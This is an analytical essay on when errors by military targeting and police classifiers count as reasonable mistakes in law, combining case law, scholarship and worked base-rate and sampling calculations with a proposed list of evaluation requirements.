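*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) sets out the clearest account of when a mistake breaks the law of war, proposed by the international lawyer Marko Milanovic. In his account, killing a civilian because of an honest and reasonable mistake of fact does not by itself violate the law. If the mistake is honest but unreasonable, the killing does violate the law, because the attacker will have failed to take some feasible precaution.

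In 1999 an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew, relying on an outdated map, believed it was a Yugoslav military supply office. Milanovic regards the mistake as honest but probably not reasonable, since there were plenty of ways to avoid it. In the same war, a NATO pilot aimed at a railway bridge and hit a train he had not known was coming. Although he now knew about the train, he fired a second bomb at the bridge and hit the train again. Members of the committee that reviewed the case for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor disagreed about whether the second attack was reckless, but the committee recommended no investigation.

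Not everyone accepts that a reasonable mistake avoids a violation. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that the basic rule against attacking civilians doesn't mention state of mind, unlike the provisions on war crimes, which suggests that the basic rule applies even to innocent errors. But she also notes that a claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia looked for an intention to target civilians before finding a violation, and that an English court in 2017 described the rule as a ban on intentional attacks. Pacholska thinks it is defensible to read the rule as requiring intent. She rejects one common argument for this reading, that states often pay victims without admitting fault. States also do this after obvious violations, so the payments don't show which attacks were lawful.

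She tests the rule on an imaginary military base whose sensors classify approaching people as threats. At night, villagers fleeing an attack run toward the base with machetes and ignore its warnings. She argues that shooting them doesn't violate the law if the commander asks sentries to look, the sentries confirm hostile intent, and nobody could feasibly have done more. If the system fires by itself, nobody has verified the target, and the state is responsible because its commander chose to deploy the system. In her view, nobody is responsible in the first case because of the law of war, and the same would be true if human sentries had raised the alarm. Her argument about that case depends on the sentries really checking the system's classification, but sentries who know that it has flagged an attacker may see a machete as confirmation.

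Milanovic's test excuses mistakes of fact, so it doesn't cover every false positive on a contested category. If Lavender flagged a taxi driver because he had bought a militant's old phone, the army was wrong about a fact. If it flagged a rescue worker and the army counted rescue workers as operatives, the army may have known who he was. Additional Protocol I protects civil defense workers, so unless he was fighting, the army's mistake was about whom the law allows it to attack, and better evidence about him wouldn't have corrected it.

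### From strict liability to war crimes

Yaël Ronen and Rebecca Crootof have proposed making states strictly liable for serious violations, so a state would have to pay however careful it had been. Suppose an army attacks 1,000 people on a list that has 90% precision, so 100 of them are attacked by mistake. Under Milanovic's test, the state owes nothing for those mistakes if its checks were reasonable, but under strict liability it pays for all 100. Victims wouldn't need access to secret test results to claim compensation, and the state would save money by reducing its errors. States have not adopted the proposal, and a state that had done everything feasible would object to paying as much per victim as a careless one.

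Strict liability would end arguments about how careful the army was, but not about who was a civilian. After an American strike at Baghuz in Syria in 2019, the military counted 16 fighters and four civilians among the dead. It did not classify another 60 as civilians, partly because women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms. Depending on how those 60 are counted, civilians made up anywhere from 5% to 80% of the dead.

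Criminal law requires more than negligence, but Hathaway and Khan argue that killing civilians recklessly can be a war crime under customary law. A person is reckless if they notice a serious and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway, and negligent if they should have noticed it but didn't. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted people on a recklessness standard, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has long supported it. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, so an honest belief that the victims were fighters is a defense there, even if it is unreasonable. Hathaway and Khan argue that this stricter requirement suits a court of last resort and doesn't limit what other courts can punish.

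The table shows whether each standard would assign responsibility for a mistaken attack on civilians.

| Standard | Careful mistake | Negligent mistake | Reckless attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime under the Rome Statute | No | No | No |
| War crime that includes recklessness | No | No | Yes |
| State responsibility under Milanovic's test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict state liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

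The legal scholar Jens Ohlin objects to counting recklessness as intent because every commander who foresees lawful harm to bystanders would then have intentionally attacked civilians. He prefers a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that expected harm to bystanders differs from recklessness about who the target is.

Testing a classifier makes the difference between negligence and recklessness more important, because a commander who has seen a 10% error rate knows about the risk. Avoiding testing might therefore seem to protect an army's officers from prosecution, but it would not protect the state under Milanovic's test, because a failure to check is a reason to call the mistake unreasonable. Knowing that the risk is 10% does not settle whether it is unjustifiable, and the tribunals used phrases such as "substantial likelihood" without giving percentages.

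### Testing weapons and checking intelligence

Mistakes can also start a war, as might happen if a state deployed autonomous submarines to answer attacks and they sank two foreign warships that were passing lawfully. The law on when a state may use force doesn't specify how careful the state has to be about the facts. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a mistaken act of self-defense might not make a state responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. The little legal writing on the subject tends to favor requiring that the mistake be made in good faith and be objectively reasonable.

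A reasonable state would at least have to train a weapon's software on enough good data, test the system during development and again in realistic conditions, and review whether the weapon can comply with the law of war. The state should also expect to encounter other countries' autonomous systems. A more demanding standard would require very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against an opposing AI system. It is uncertain whether governments would regard these extra steps as part of ordinary reasonableness. There is a good case for making the state prove afterward that its testing was adequate, since it holds the records.

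None of this settles how well a weapon must perform in testing. Vincent Boulanin of the Swedish peace institute SIPRI wrote in 2015 that a weapon might recognize a lawful target 30, 80 or 100 percent of the time, and that reviewers could decide only case by case what was acceptable. Those percentages measure sensitivity, the share of lawful targets recognized, which matters less here than false alarms. If the submarines face one real attack in a million encounters and wrongly fire in one harmless encounter in 100,000, they will fire by mistake about ten times for each real attack.

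Commanders also depend on intelligence they can't check. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* (2025) argues that they need to understand how analysts work when deciding whether a target is military, whether harm to civilians would be excessive, and which precautions to take. Some scholars would also give intelligence agencies their own duty of care, alongside the reasonable commander's. Otherwise, a commander could reasonably trust a carelessly prepared report.

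Pacholska asks whether wrong intelligence from an AI system is a mistake of fact or a technical error. Lawyers have traditionally not treated harm from a technical error as a violation, and she warns against classifying every AI failure as one. Many false positives are not technical errors. If a classifier's flags are wrong 10% of the time both in testing and in use, it hasn't malfunctioned, because the army knew how often its flags would be wrong when it chose to use it.

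### Mistakes of fact and law by American police

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures. Police generally need probable cause to arrest someone or search a car, but only reasonable suspicion, a weaker standard, to stop someone briefly. In *Hill v. California* (1971), officers had probable cause to arrest a man named Hill. They went to his apartment and arrested a visitor who resembled him, even though the visitor showed identification in another name. The Supreme Court upheld the arrest because the Constitution requires "sufficient probability, not certainty".

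In *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987), Baltimore police had a warrant to search a third-floor apartment but didn't realize there were two on that floor. They found heroin in the wrong one. The Court judged the warrant by what the officers had told the judge or "had a duty to discover and to disclose". The officers had looked at the building and checked with the utility company, so their mistake was reasonable. Once they learned there were two apartments, they had to stop searching the wrong one.

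This resembles the duty to verify a target and call off an attack, but the American duty is weaker. In *District of Columbia v. Wesby* (2018), the Supreme Court held that officers with probable cause don't have to rule out a suspect's innocent explanation. So an officer may act on facts that a soldier would have to check further if feasible. The difference makes some sense, because a court can release a wrongly arrested person.

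American law also excuses some mistakes about the law itself. In 2009, a sergeant in North Carolina stopped a car because one of its two brake lights was out. Its owner, Nicholas Heien, agreed to a search, and the sergeant found cocaine. A state appeals court ruled that the law required only one working brake light, so Heien's car had been legal. In *Heien v. North Carolina* (2014), the Supreme Court still upheld the stop, 8–1. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "to be reasonable is not to be perfect", but that an officer gains nothing from "a sloppy study of the laws". Justice Elena Kagan added that such a mistake is excusable only if the law is genuinely ambiguous.

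*Heien* is the closest of these cases to an error about a contested category. The sergeant saw the broken light correctly but misread the law on whether it was an offense. If a police force had used software to apply the same reading to every passing car, it could have flagged thousands of legal cars even if the software identified every broken brake light correctly. The ambiguity would excuse the early stops, but the force would have to change the software after the court settled the law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, the lone dissenter, thought that the reasonableness of a stop should depend on the officer's view of the facts and on the actual law. Under her rule, the sergeant's stop would have been unlawful.

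### Errors in a police database

A classifier often gets its facts from a database that another office maintains. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an Alabama investigator asked whether there was a warrant for Bennie Herring. A clerk in the neighboring county found one in her database, and officers arrested Herring and found drugs and a gun. A court had recalled the warrant five months earlier, but nobody had updated the database. The clerk discovered the mistake within 15 minutes, too late to prevent the arrest.

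In *Herring*, the Supreme Court assumed that the arrest was unconstitutional but allowed the evidence by five votes to four. Courts exclude illegally obtained evidence to deter police misconduct, and Roberts thought that excluding it over one negligent bookkeeping error would deter too little. Courts could still exclude evidence obtained through deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or through "recurring or systemic negligence". *Herring* therefore concerns the consequences of a violation, which the Court did not find in *Heien*.

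Roberts noted that the two clerks could remember no similar mistake. That is weak evidence that the database was accurate, because an outdated warrant comes to light only when someone checks it. Suppose 50 of a county's 10,000 warrants are out of date and police act on 200 random entries a year. They would make about one wrongful arrest a year, and each could look like an isolated error. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg asked in dissent how a defendant without money could show that errors were systemic. An audit could show it, but the police have little incentive to conduct one if going without it helps them call each error isolated.

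### Whether a statistic can justify a search

Courts usually want police to have a reason to suspect the particular person. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that police with a warrant to search a bar could not search a customer just because he was there. But in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), it allowed police to arrest all three men in a car containing cocaine after none of them admitted owning it. The Court also described probable cause in *Pringle* as "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Neither decision settles what police may do with a classifier that scores each person separately by comparing them with others.

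Suppose a company sells police a tool for spotting people illegally carrying guns, and calls it "80% accurate". In a crowd of 10,000 people, 100 are illegally carrying guns. The chance that a flagged person is one of them depends on what the 80% measures.

| What the 80% measures | Chance that a flagged person has an illegal gun |
|---|---|
| Share of all 10,000 people classified correctly | 3.9%, if the tool is right about 80% of carriers and 80% of everyone else |
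| Share of carriers whom the tool flags | 45% if it wrongly flags 1% of the others; 3.9% if it wrongly flags 20% |
| Share of flagged people who are carrying | 80% on average |
| Share of flagged people whom police later arrest | Unknown, since an arrest may be for something else |

Emily Berman argues in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (2020) that an algorithm's prediction alone is not individualized suspicion, however accurate it is. The algorithm uses only the inputs its designers chose, while the law requires someone to consider all the circumstances. This objection applies even to a tool with 80% precision. Suppose that of 100 flagged people, 20 wear the uniform of an armed security firm, and only two of those carry a gun illegally. The other 80 include 78 illegal carriers. An officer who can see the uniforms should estimate the chance of illegal carrying at 10% for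 people in uniform and about 98% for the rest, instead of relying on the 80% average for both.

But Berman's argument is weaker if the officer has looked and found nothing to distinguish the flagged person from the others, because the 80% is then the best estimate available. Courts also accept similar evidence from dogs. Under *Florida v. Harris*, a trained dog's alert can justify a search, even though its value as evidence comes from the dog's performance on other cars.

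In *"Plausible Cause"* (2017), Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that police must instead be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, so that a judge can examine the reasoning. A tool that gave only a score would fail this requirement even at 80% precision. If an explanation showed that the tool relies mainly on a person's neighborhood, a judge could ask whether the 80% reflects who carries guns or just where police make arrests. The drawback is that police would have to ignore some accurate predictions that nobody can explain, while an officer could still offer a plausible story that is usually wrong.

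In *Quantifying Criminal Procedure* (2016), Ric Simmons argues that algorithms can be more accurate and more open to scrutiny than officers' hunches, and that courts should put numbers on their legal standards. New York's stop records give him some support. According to the ruling in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), police made 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012, and 88% led to neither an arrest nor a summons. Officers found a weapon in 1.5% of frisks. A tool with 80% precision would do much better. But if a tool had 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate, only 3.9% of its flags would be correct in the example, and a judge who applied a numerical standard to the advertised 80% would approve searches on very little evidence.

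In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), Andrew Selbst proposes letting police adopt such tools only after they publish an assessment of how well each option works and whether it would harm some groups more than others. The police would then have to state what the 80% measures before anyone relied on it. The officer still wouldn't know whether a particular flagged person is one of the 20% whom the tool gets wrong.

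### One decision or the whole system

American judges and war crimes tribunals both ask what a person, before acting, could reasonably have concluded from the information they had or should have obtained. Neither has set a minimum probability. That is understandable, since the time available and the harm of a mistake vary, but it leaves an army or police force without a target when it tests a classifier.

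It is also unclear which decision has to be reasonable. Suppose officers act on 1,000 flags from a system with 90% precision. Each officer can say that the flag was very probably right, but the person who approved the system knew that about 100 would be wrong. If a five-minute check would have caught half of these errors, about 50 were avoidable, although nobody could have said in advance whom they would affect.

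*Herring* treats recurring negligence differently from an isolated error, which leaves room for considering the whole system. In the law of war, Hathaway and Khan find that courts and investigators treat each incident separately and have no mechanism for dealing with systemic errors. They examined more than 1,300 of the American military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria and found the same kinds of failure repeatedly. They argue that prosecuting more individuals won't fix faulty systems, and that the law should emphasize a state's duty to correct them.

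Which decision a court examines can determine whether it holds anyone responsible. If an army gives its officers 20 seconds per target and tells them they needn't look at the underlying intelligence, an officer who approves a wrong name may have acted reasonably on the little he knew. A court that examined only his decision would excuse the mistake because of the rules that made it likely. To find fault, it would have to examine the army's decision to set those rules.

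## What an evaluation must show before an error counts as reasonable

The law excuses a mistake that a careful person with the same information could have made, but it doesn't specify what that person should know about a classifier. No treaty, court or testing manual contains the list below. It is a proposal that combines the legal tests with the failures in the earlier cases. An evaluation should provide:

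1. A written definition of the category, and a named person or body to rule on disputed cases.
2. The classifier's scores under each definition that an informed person could defend.
3. Its precision over the plausible range of base rates in the field.
4. A check of people drawn at random in the field, including people the classifier did not flag.
5. A new check whenever the threshold, the population or the definition changes.
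6. A comparison with the method the classifier replaces, on the same cases.
7. A way to find errors once the classifier is in use, and to undo them.

Meeting all seven requirements gives a court or an inquiry the facts it needs to decide whether an error was reasonable. It doesn't make the error reasonable, because the law sets no minimum precision.

### A million residents

Suppose an army controls a region of a million people and uses a classifier to find members of an armed group, whom it then detains. The classifier flags 90% of members and 1% of everyone else. Intelligence officers believe that between 0.5% and 2% of residents are members. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that the two flag rates stay the same across that range.

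| Share who are members | Members flagged | Others flagged | Precision | Members missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% | 500 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% | 2,000 |

The evaluator should report the whole range, not just the middle row. Suppose the army agrees to detain people on a flag alone only if most of those flagged are members. (The right minimum depends on the harm of each kind of error.) Precision exceeds 50% when the base rate exceeds f / (s + f), where f is the false positive rate and s the sensitivity. Here the threshold is 0.01 / 0.91, or 1.1%, so the classifier meets this standard only in the upper part of the officers' range. A commander who relied on it would need evidence that more than 1.1% of residents are members, and an estimate of 0.5% to 2% isn't enough.

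### Who counts as a member

Suppose the officers count everyone who works regularly for the group as a member, while the army's lawyers count only people with a role in the fighting. The lawyers' definition excludes a fifth of the people the officers count, mostly cooks and drivers. If the classifier flags them as often as it flags fighters, a fifth of the flags that are correct under the officers' definition are wrong under the lawyers' definition.

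| Share who are members, wide definition | Share, narrow definition | Precision, wide | Precision, narrow | Wrongly flagged, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 31% | 25% | 10,850 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 48% | 38% | 11,700 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 65% | 52% | 13,400 |

As in the watchlist example, the false positive rate also rises, here from 1% to about 1.2%. An evaluator who changed only the base rate would get 42% in the middle row instead of 38%.

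The assumption about cooks and drivers matters little. At a base rate of 1%, the classifier misses 1,000 of the 10,000 members under the wide definition. Even if all the missed members are among the 2,000 cooks and drivers, the classifier still flags the other 1,000. Precision under the narrow definition is therefore between 37% and 42%, however many cooks and drivers the classifier flags.

Because both the definition and the base rate are uncertain, precision could be from about 25% to 65%. Under the narrow definition, most flags are correct only if at least 1.8% of residents meet the wide definition.

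The army has a reason to prefer the wide definition, because under it 1,800 wrongful detentions in the middle row count as correct. Whoever rules on disputed cases should therefore not be responsible for the number of detentions, and should settle the definition before seeing the results. Reviewers should also record what each person did for the group instead of just "member" or "not a member", so that anyone who defines membership differently can recalculate the scores from the same files.

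### How many people to check

The table gives sample sizes at 95% confidence for a base rate of 1% under the wide definition. These sizes account for chance but not for mistakes by the people checking.

| Quantity | Random sample | What the sample supports |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 400 flagged people | An estimate within 5 percentage points |
| False positive rate, if there are no errors | 3,000 known non-members | A rate under about 0.1% |
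| False positive rate, if it is near 1% | 9,500 known non-members | An estimate within 0.2 percentage points |
| Members missed | 3,000 unflagged people | Typically, anywhere from 200 to 2,900 |
| Members missed | 94,000 unflagged people | An estimate within 20% |
| Members missed, with stratified sampling | 25,500 unflagged people | An estimate within about 20% |

Precision is the easiest metric to measure because the army already has a list of flagged people. The people checking that list need evidence the classifier didn't use.

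If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no errors among n non-members is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3 / f, so an error-free test supports a rate below about 3 / n. An error-free test on 3,000 non-members would greatly strengthen the army's case, since a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise precision to between 82% and 95% under the wide definition. An error-free test on 300 supports only a rate below about 1%. The people tested also have to resemble the non-members in the field, because testers would learn little from 3,000 pensioners about young men who share phones and addresses with members.

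Missed members are much harder to count. There are 1,000 of them among 981,100 unflagged people, so checkers who examine 3,000 of those people can expect to find about three. Finding three would be consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 76% to 98%. If the checkers found none, they could conclude that the classifier had missed fewer than about 980 members.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of people the checkers must examine. They divide the unflagged people by score and examine a larger share of those just below the threshold, where missed members are more common. Suppose the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged people include 900 missed members, and the other 931,100 include 100. The checkers draw a random sample from each group, multiply the share of members in each sample by the size of its group, and add the two results. With about 10,400 people from the high-scoring group and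 15,100 from the rest, the estimate is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 94,000 of all the unflagged people.

The checkers can't skip people with low scores. If they examined only 1,800 of them and found no members, there could still be about 1,550 members among the rest. Stratifying also helps less when the classifier never learned to recognize some type of member, as can happen with selective labels, because those members may be scattered among the people with low scores.

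A second reviewer should examine every apparent miss, because labeling mistakes can outnumber real cases when the category is rare, as in estimates of how often people see harmful posts. If about one item in 1,000 belongs to the category, and checkers wrongly include one in 1,000 of the rest, about half the items they label as members will be mistakes.

Once the army has checked both groups, it can estimate the base rate instead of relying on its officers' guess. It multiplies the number of flags by the measured precision, adds the estimated number of misses, and divides by a million.

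### When a result goes out of date

Suppose the army wants more detentions and lowers the threshold. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 95%, and the false positive rate from 1% to 2%. At a base rate of 1%, the list grows from 18,900 people to 29,300, but only 500 of the 10,400 added people are members. Precision falls to 32% for the whole list and is 5% among the added people. As with Lavender, the earlier check can't reveal the drop. A sample of 100 added people would contain about five members, enough to conclude that precision in that group is very probably below 12%.

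A classifier's precision can fall when the population changes, even if the software stays the same. If the army moves the classifier to a city where many people share phones and it wrongly flags 3% of non-members, precision falls to 23%. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes this as a known limitation of AI systems, which tend to fail in environments they were not designed for.

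Evaluating a classifier under a new definition takes less fieldwork than evaluating it in a new city. If the reviewers recorded what each person did, they can relabel the people they have already checked.

### Comparison with the old method

An army that says its classifier is better than its analysts has to test both on the same population. Suppose analysts working without the software also pick 18,900 of the million residents, and 8,000 people are on both lists. Any errors among those 8,000 count equally against both lists, so to compare the lists, checkers only need to examine the people who are on only one of them.

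The checkers sample 400 of the 10,900 people whom only the classifier picked and 400 of the 10,900 whom only the analysts picked, without knowing which list each name came from. If 30% of the classifier's sampled picks and 20% of the analysts' are members, the classifier found about 1,090 more members than the analysts, give or take 650. That would be good evidence for the classifier when the two lists are the same length.

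If the old method produced a much shorter list, as reportedly happened before Lavender, the evaluator should also report the total number of wrongful detentions under each method.

The test should also include the officers who act on the flags. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false positive in an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack unless something stops it, while one in decision-support software causes harm only if a person accepts it. The army can measure how often its officers accept false positives by mixing the files of 100 known non-members with the real flags. If officers reject 30 of those 100 files, they catch roughly 30% of errors, with a plausible range of 21% to 40%. Wrongful detentions would then fall from 9,900 to about 6,900, and precision would rise to 57%, provided the officers never rejected a real member.

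### Finding errors in use

A small monthly check can detect a serious decline in precision. Suppose reviewers examine 100 randomly chosen flags each month and suspend the classifier if 35 or fewer are correct. With precision at 48%, they would suspend it by chance less than once in 100 months. If precision dropped to 25%, they would almost certainly suspend it in the first month.

The army also has to look for other errors with the same cause. If a hearing reveals that the classifier flagged a man because his phone number used to belong to a member, the army should search its records for everyone else with a reassigned number. It can do this only if it has kept the reasons for each flag and recorded the flags that proved wrong.

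The army can release a man it has wrongly detained, but if it used the same list for airstrikes, it would have to catch errors before the strike. Evidence that might justify detaining someone for a day pending a hearing would therefore be far too weak to justify an attack.

### Errors known in advance

If the army knows before the first arrest that about 9,900 of its 18,900 detentions will be wrong, it is doubtful whether the wrong detentions are mistakes at all. Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, raise this objection against the American military, which called its 2021 drone strike in Kabul an "honest mistake". They rely on Neta Crawford's distinction between genuine accidents, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and "systemic collateral damage", which recurs predictably because of an organization's rules and practices.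 Crawford found that killings of civilians rose and fell as American rules of engagement changed, which suggests that the military had some control over how many civilians it killed.

Talbert and Wolfendale accept that a drone pilot may honestly and reasonably believe that a target is lawful. The military divides information among many people, so the pilot may not know why somebody selected the target or how often such selections are wrong. But Talbert and Wolfendale argue that the institution is to blame if its rules show too little concern for civilians. As a test, they ask whether American planners would accept the same level of care if a foreign military's operations put American civilians at risk.

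This objection works against an army that calls all 9,900 detentions honest mistakes, because whoever approved the system knew the error rate. But knowing the rate in advance doesn't prove indifference. Talbert and Wolfendale themselves say that a military can care as much as it should and still kill civilians by accident.

An evaluator can measure how many errors were avoidable. If a ten-minute review of each file caught half the wrong flags, 3,150 hours of work would spare 4,950 people from detention. If the army skips the review without good reason, it can't reasonably call those 4,950 detentions mistakes. The review would not prevent the other 4,950, and the army knowingly imposed that risk, so it has to justify using the classifier at all.

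Talbert and Wolfendale conclude that few if any civilian deaths from American drone strikes are honest mistakes. They support this mainly with general features of the military, such as secrecy and fragmented information. To establish how many deaths were avoidable, they would have to compare the checks made before individual strikes with those that were feasible at the time.

### A stricter test for machines than for people

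Infantry officers do not have to provide an error rate measured on 3,000 known civilians. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics judge autonomous weapons against an idealized human. People have biases and get angry, and a soldier who genuinely mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank commits no war crime. In Heller's view, a lack of accountability for machine errors matters only if it is worse than the existing lack for human errors. By the same reasoning, a demanding test for classifiers could keep a less accurate human method in use.

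Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that human and machine errors can't be compared cleanly. States haven't agreed on how much error is tolerable, and there are no statistics on human targeting errors. The two kinds of error are also entangled, since people label the training data and choose what counts as suspicious, and the software's output then influences officers' decisions. Bo adds that the law requires judgment about context, which a recognition test doesn't measure.

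Bo asks whether a 50% or a 70% error rate would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate. The answer depends on which group the rate is measured over, as it does for the gun-detection tool advertised as "80% accurate". In the middle row of the first table, the classifier misclassifies 1.1% of all residents, 1% of non-members and 52% of the people it flags. A 50% limit would allow the classifier by the first two measures and prohibit it by the third.

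The missing statistics are a good reason to test officers too. An army can give officers the same files, have the same reviewers check their answers, and compare officers working alone with officers using the software. Comparing the two complete processes also deals with the entanglement Bo describes, because nobody has to assign each error to a person or a machine. Until somebody runs such a test, neither side can claim that its preferred method makes fewer mistakes.

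There is still a case for demanding more evidence before introducing a classifier. A fault in the software can affect all million residents at once, while one officer's bad habit affects only the cases they handle. Rerunning software on thousands of old files is also easier than asking officers to judge them again. But if the classifier did better in a fair comparison, rejecting it because its error rate is known and the officers' rate is not would harm more people than using it.

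### When nobody can establish the truth

In war, the army may never learn who was a member. Witnesses flee, records burn and the person may be dead. Some evidence usually becomes available later, such as captured membership lists or interviews with relatives, but it won't settle every case.

The evaluator should keep unresolved cases separate instead of dropping them. Suppose reviewers check 400 flagged people and find 150 members, 170 non-members and 80 whose status they can't determine. Dropping the 80 gives a precision of 47%. Counting them first as non-members and then as members gives a range of 37.5% to 57.5%, before allowing for sampling error. For a decision to attack, the lower figure is safer to use, since the law of war presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

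Checking 25,500 unflagged residents would probably be impossible in a war zone, so the army might never learn the classifier's sensitivity. But it doesn't need that figure to estimate how many of the people it detains are innocent. An army that can't check a few hundred flagged people has no measured precision to cite in its defense. It could still use the software to decide where to look for more evidence, as long as it had another basis for each detention or attack.

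### A number as a license

A numerical limit on errors can encourage an army to stop improving once its error rate falls below that limit. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that advertised success rates can be deceptive because some systems keep changing as they learn from new data. She adds that even a low error rate puts thousands of civilians at risk when software proposes targets at an unprecedented pace.

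A rule that allowed a false positive rate of 1% would permit 9,900 wrongful detentions among a million people and 99,000 among ten million. A rule based on precision is easy to manipulate. If the army in the example added 1,000 known members from another region to its list of 18,900 people to detain, precision would rise from 48% to just over 50%, even though it would still detain the same innocent people.

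Fixing the definition and the population in advance prevents this kind of manipulation. The army should also treat any limit as a minimum condition, set a separate limit on the total number of people wrongly detained, and correct easily avoided errors even when it is within both limits. Omitting the number from the rules doesn't protect anyone, because an army that detains everyone on the list accepts the same 9,900 errors whether or not somebody has written the figure down.

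### What official testing rules require

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for testing AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions and covers part of the list.

| Proposed requirement | Closest provision in the manual |
|---|---|
| Written category and someone to rule on it | Documents describing the data, which can include how staff labeled it; no procedure for disputed labels |
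| Scores under each definition | None |
| Precision over a range of base rates | Accuracy, precision and recall, but no range of base rates |
| Random field sample, including unflagged cases | Realistic test data withheld from developers, which may be partly or wholly synthetic |
| Fresh check after a change | A monitoring plan, criteria that trigger new tests, and timely detection of changes in the data |
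| Comparison with the old method | Tests of people and software working together, but no comparison on the same cases |
| Finding and undoing errors | Records of unexpected outcomes and support for returning to an earlier version; nothing on people wrongly flagged |

The manual is strongest on retesting and on keeping test data away from developers. Its requirement for realistic data doesn't solve the base-rate problem. A realistic test set of 10,000 residents would contain about 100 members, enough to measure sensitivity only to within six percentage points. Testers who add more members must adjust the measured precision to the field's base rate, but the manual doesn't include this step. The manual also excludes generative AI until testing procedures for it mature.

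The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires rigorous, realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but it doesn't apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapons. Software that only proposes names might therefore fall outside it. Blanchard and Bruun note that the line can blur. The Patriot missile system, for instance, has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to engage a target, and an automatic mode, in which the system does. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives separate guidance on testing during development.

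The 2023 weapons directive may no longer be current. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Both deadlines have passed. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". By this definition, a classifier that flags every cook and driver would be reliable if the army required it to do so, whether or not the law allows their detention.

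Civilian rules have similar gaps. The European Union's AI Act (2024) exempts systems used only for military purposes. Once its rules for high-risk civilian systems apply, Article 15 will require an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state their accuracy measures in the instructions for use. Article 10 will require test data that sufficiently represent the people on whom the system will be used. Neither article requires providers to report precision at several base rates or scores under competing definitions. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends realistic test sets and attention to false positive and false negative rates, but it is voluntary.

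A bill approved by a US Senate committee would add requirements that the American military's rules on autonomous weapons lack. It would write the existing review of these weapons into law, specify testing criteria and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.
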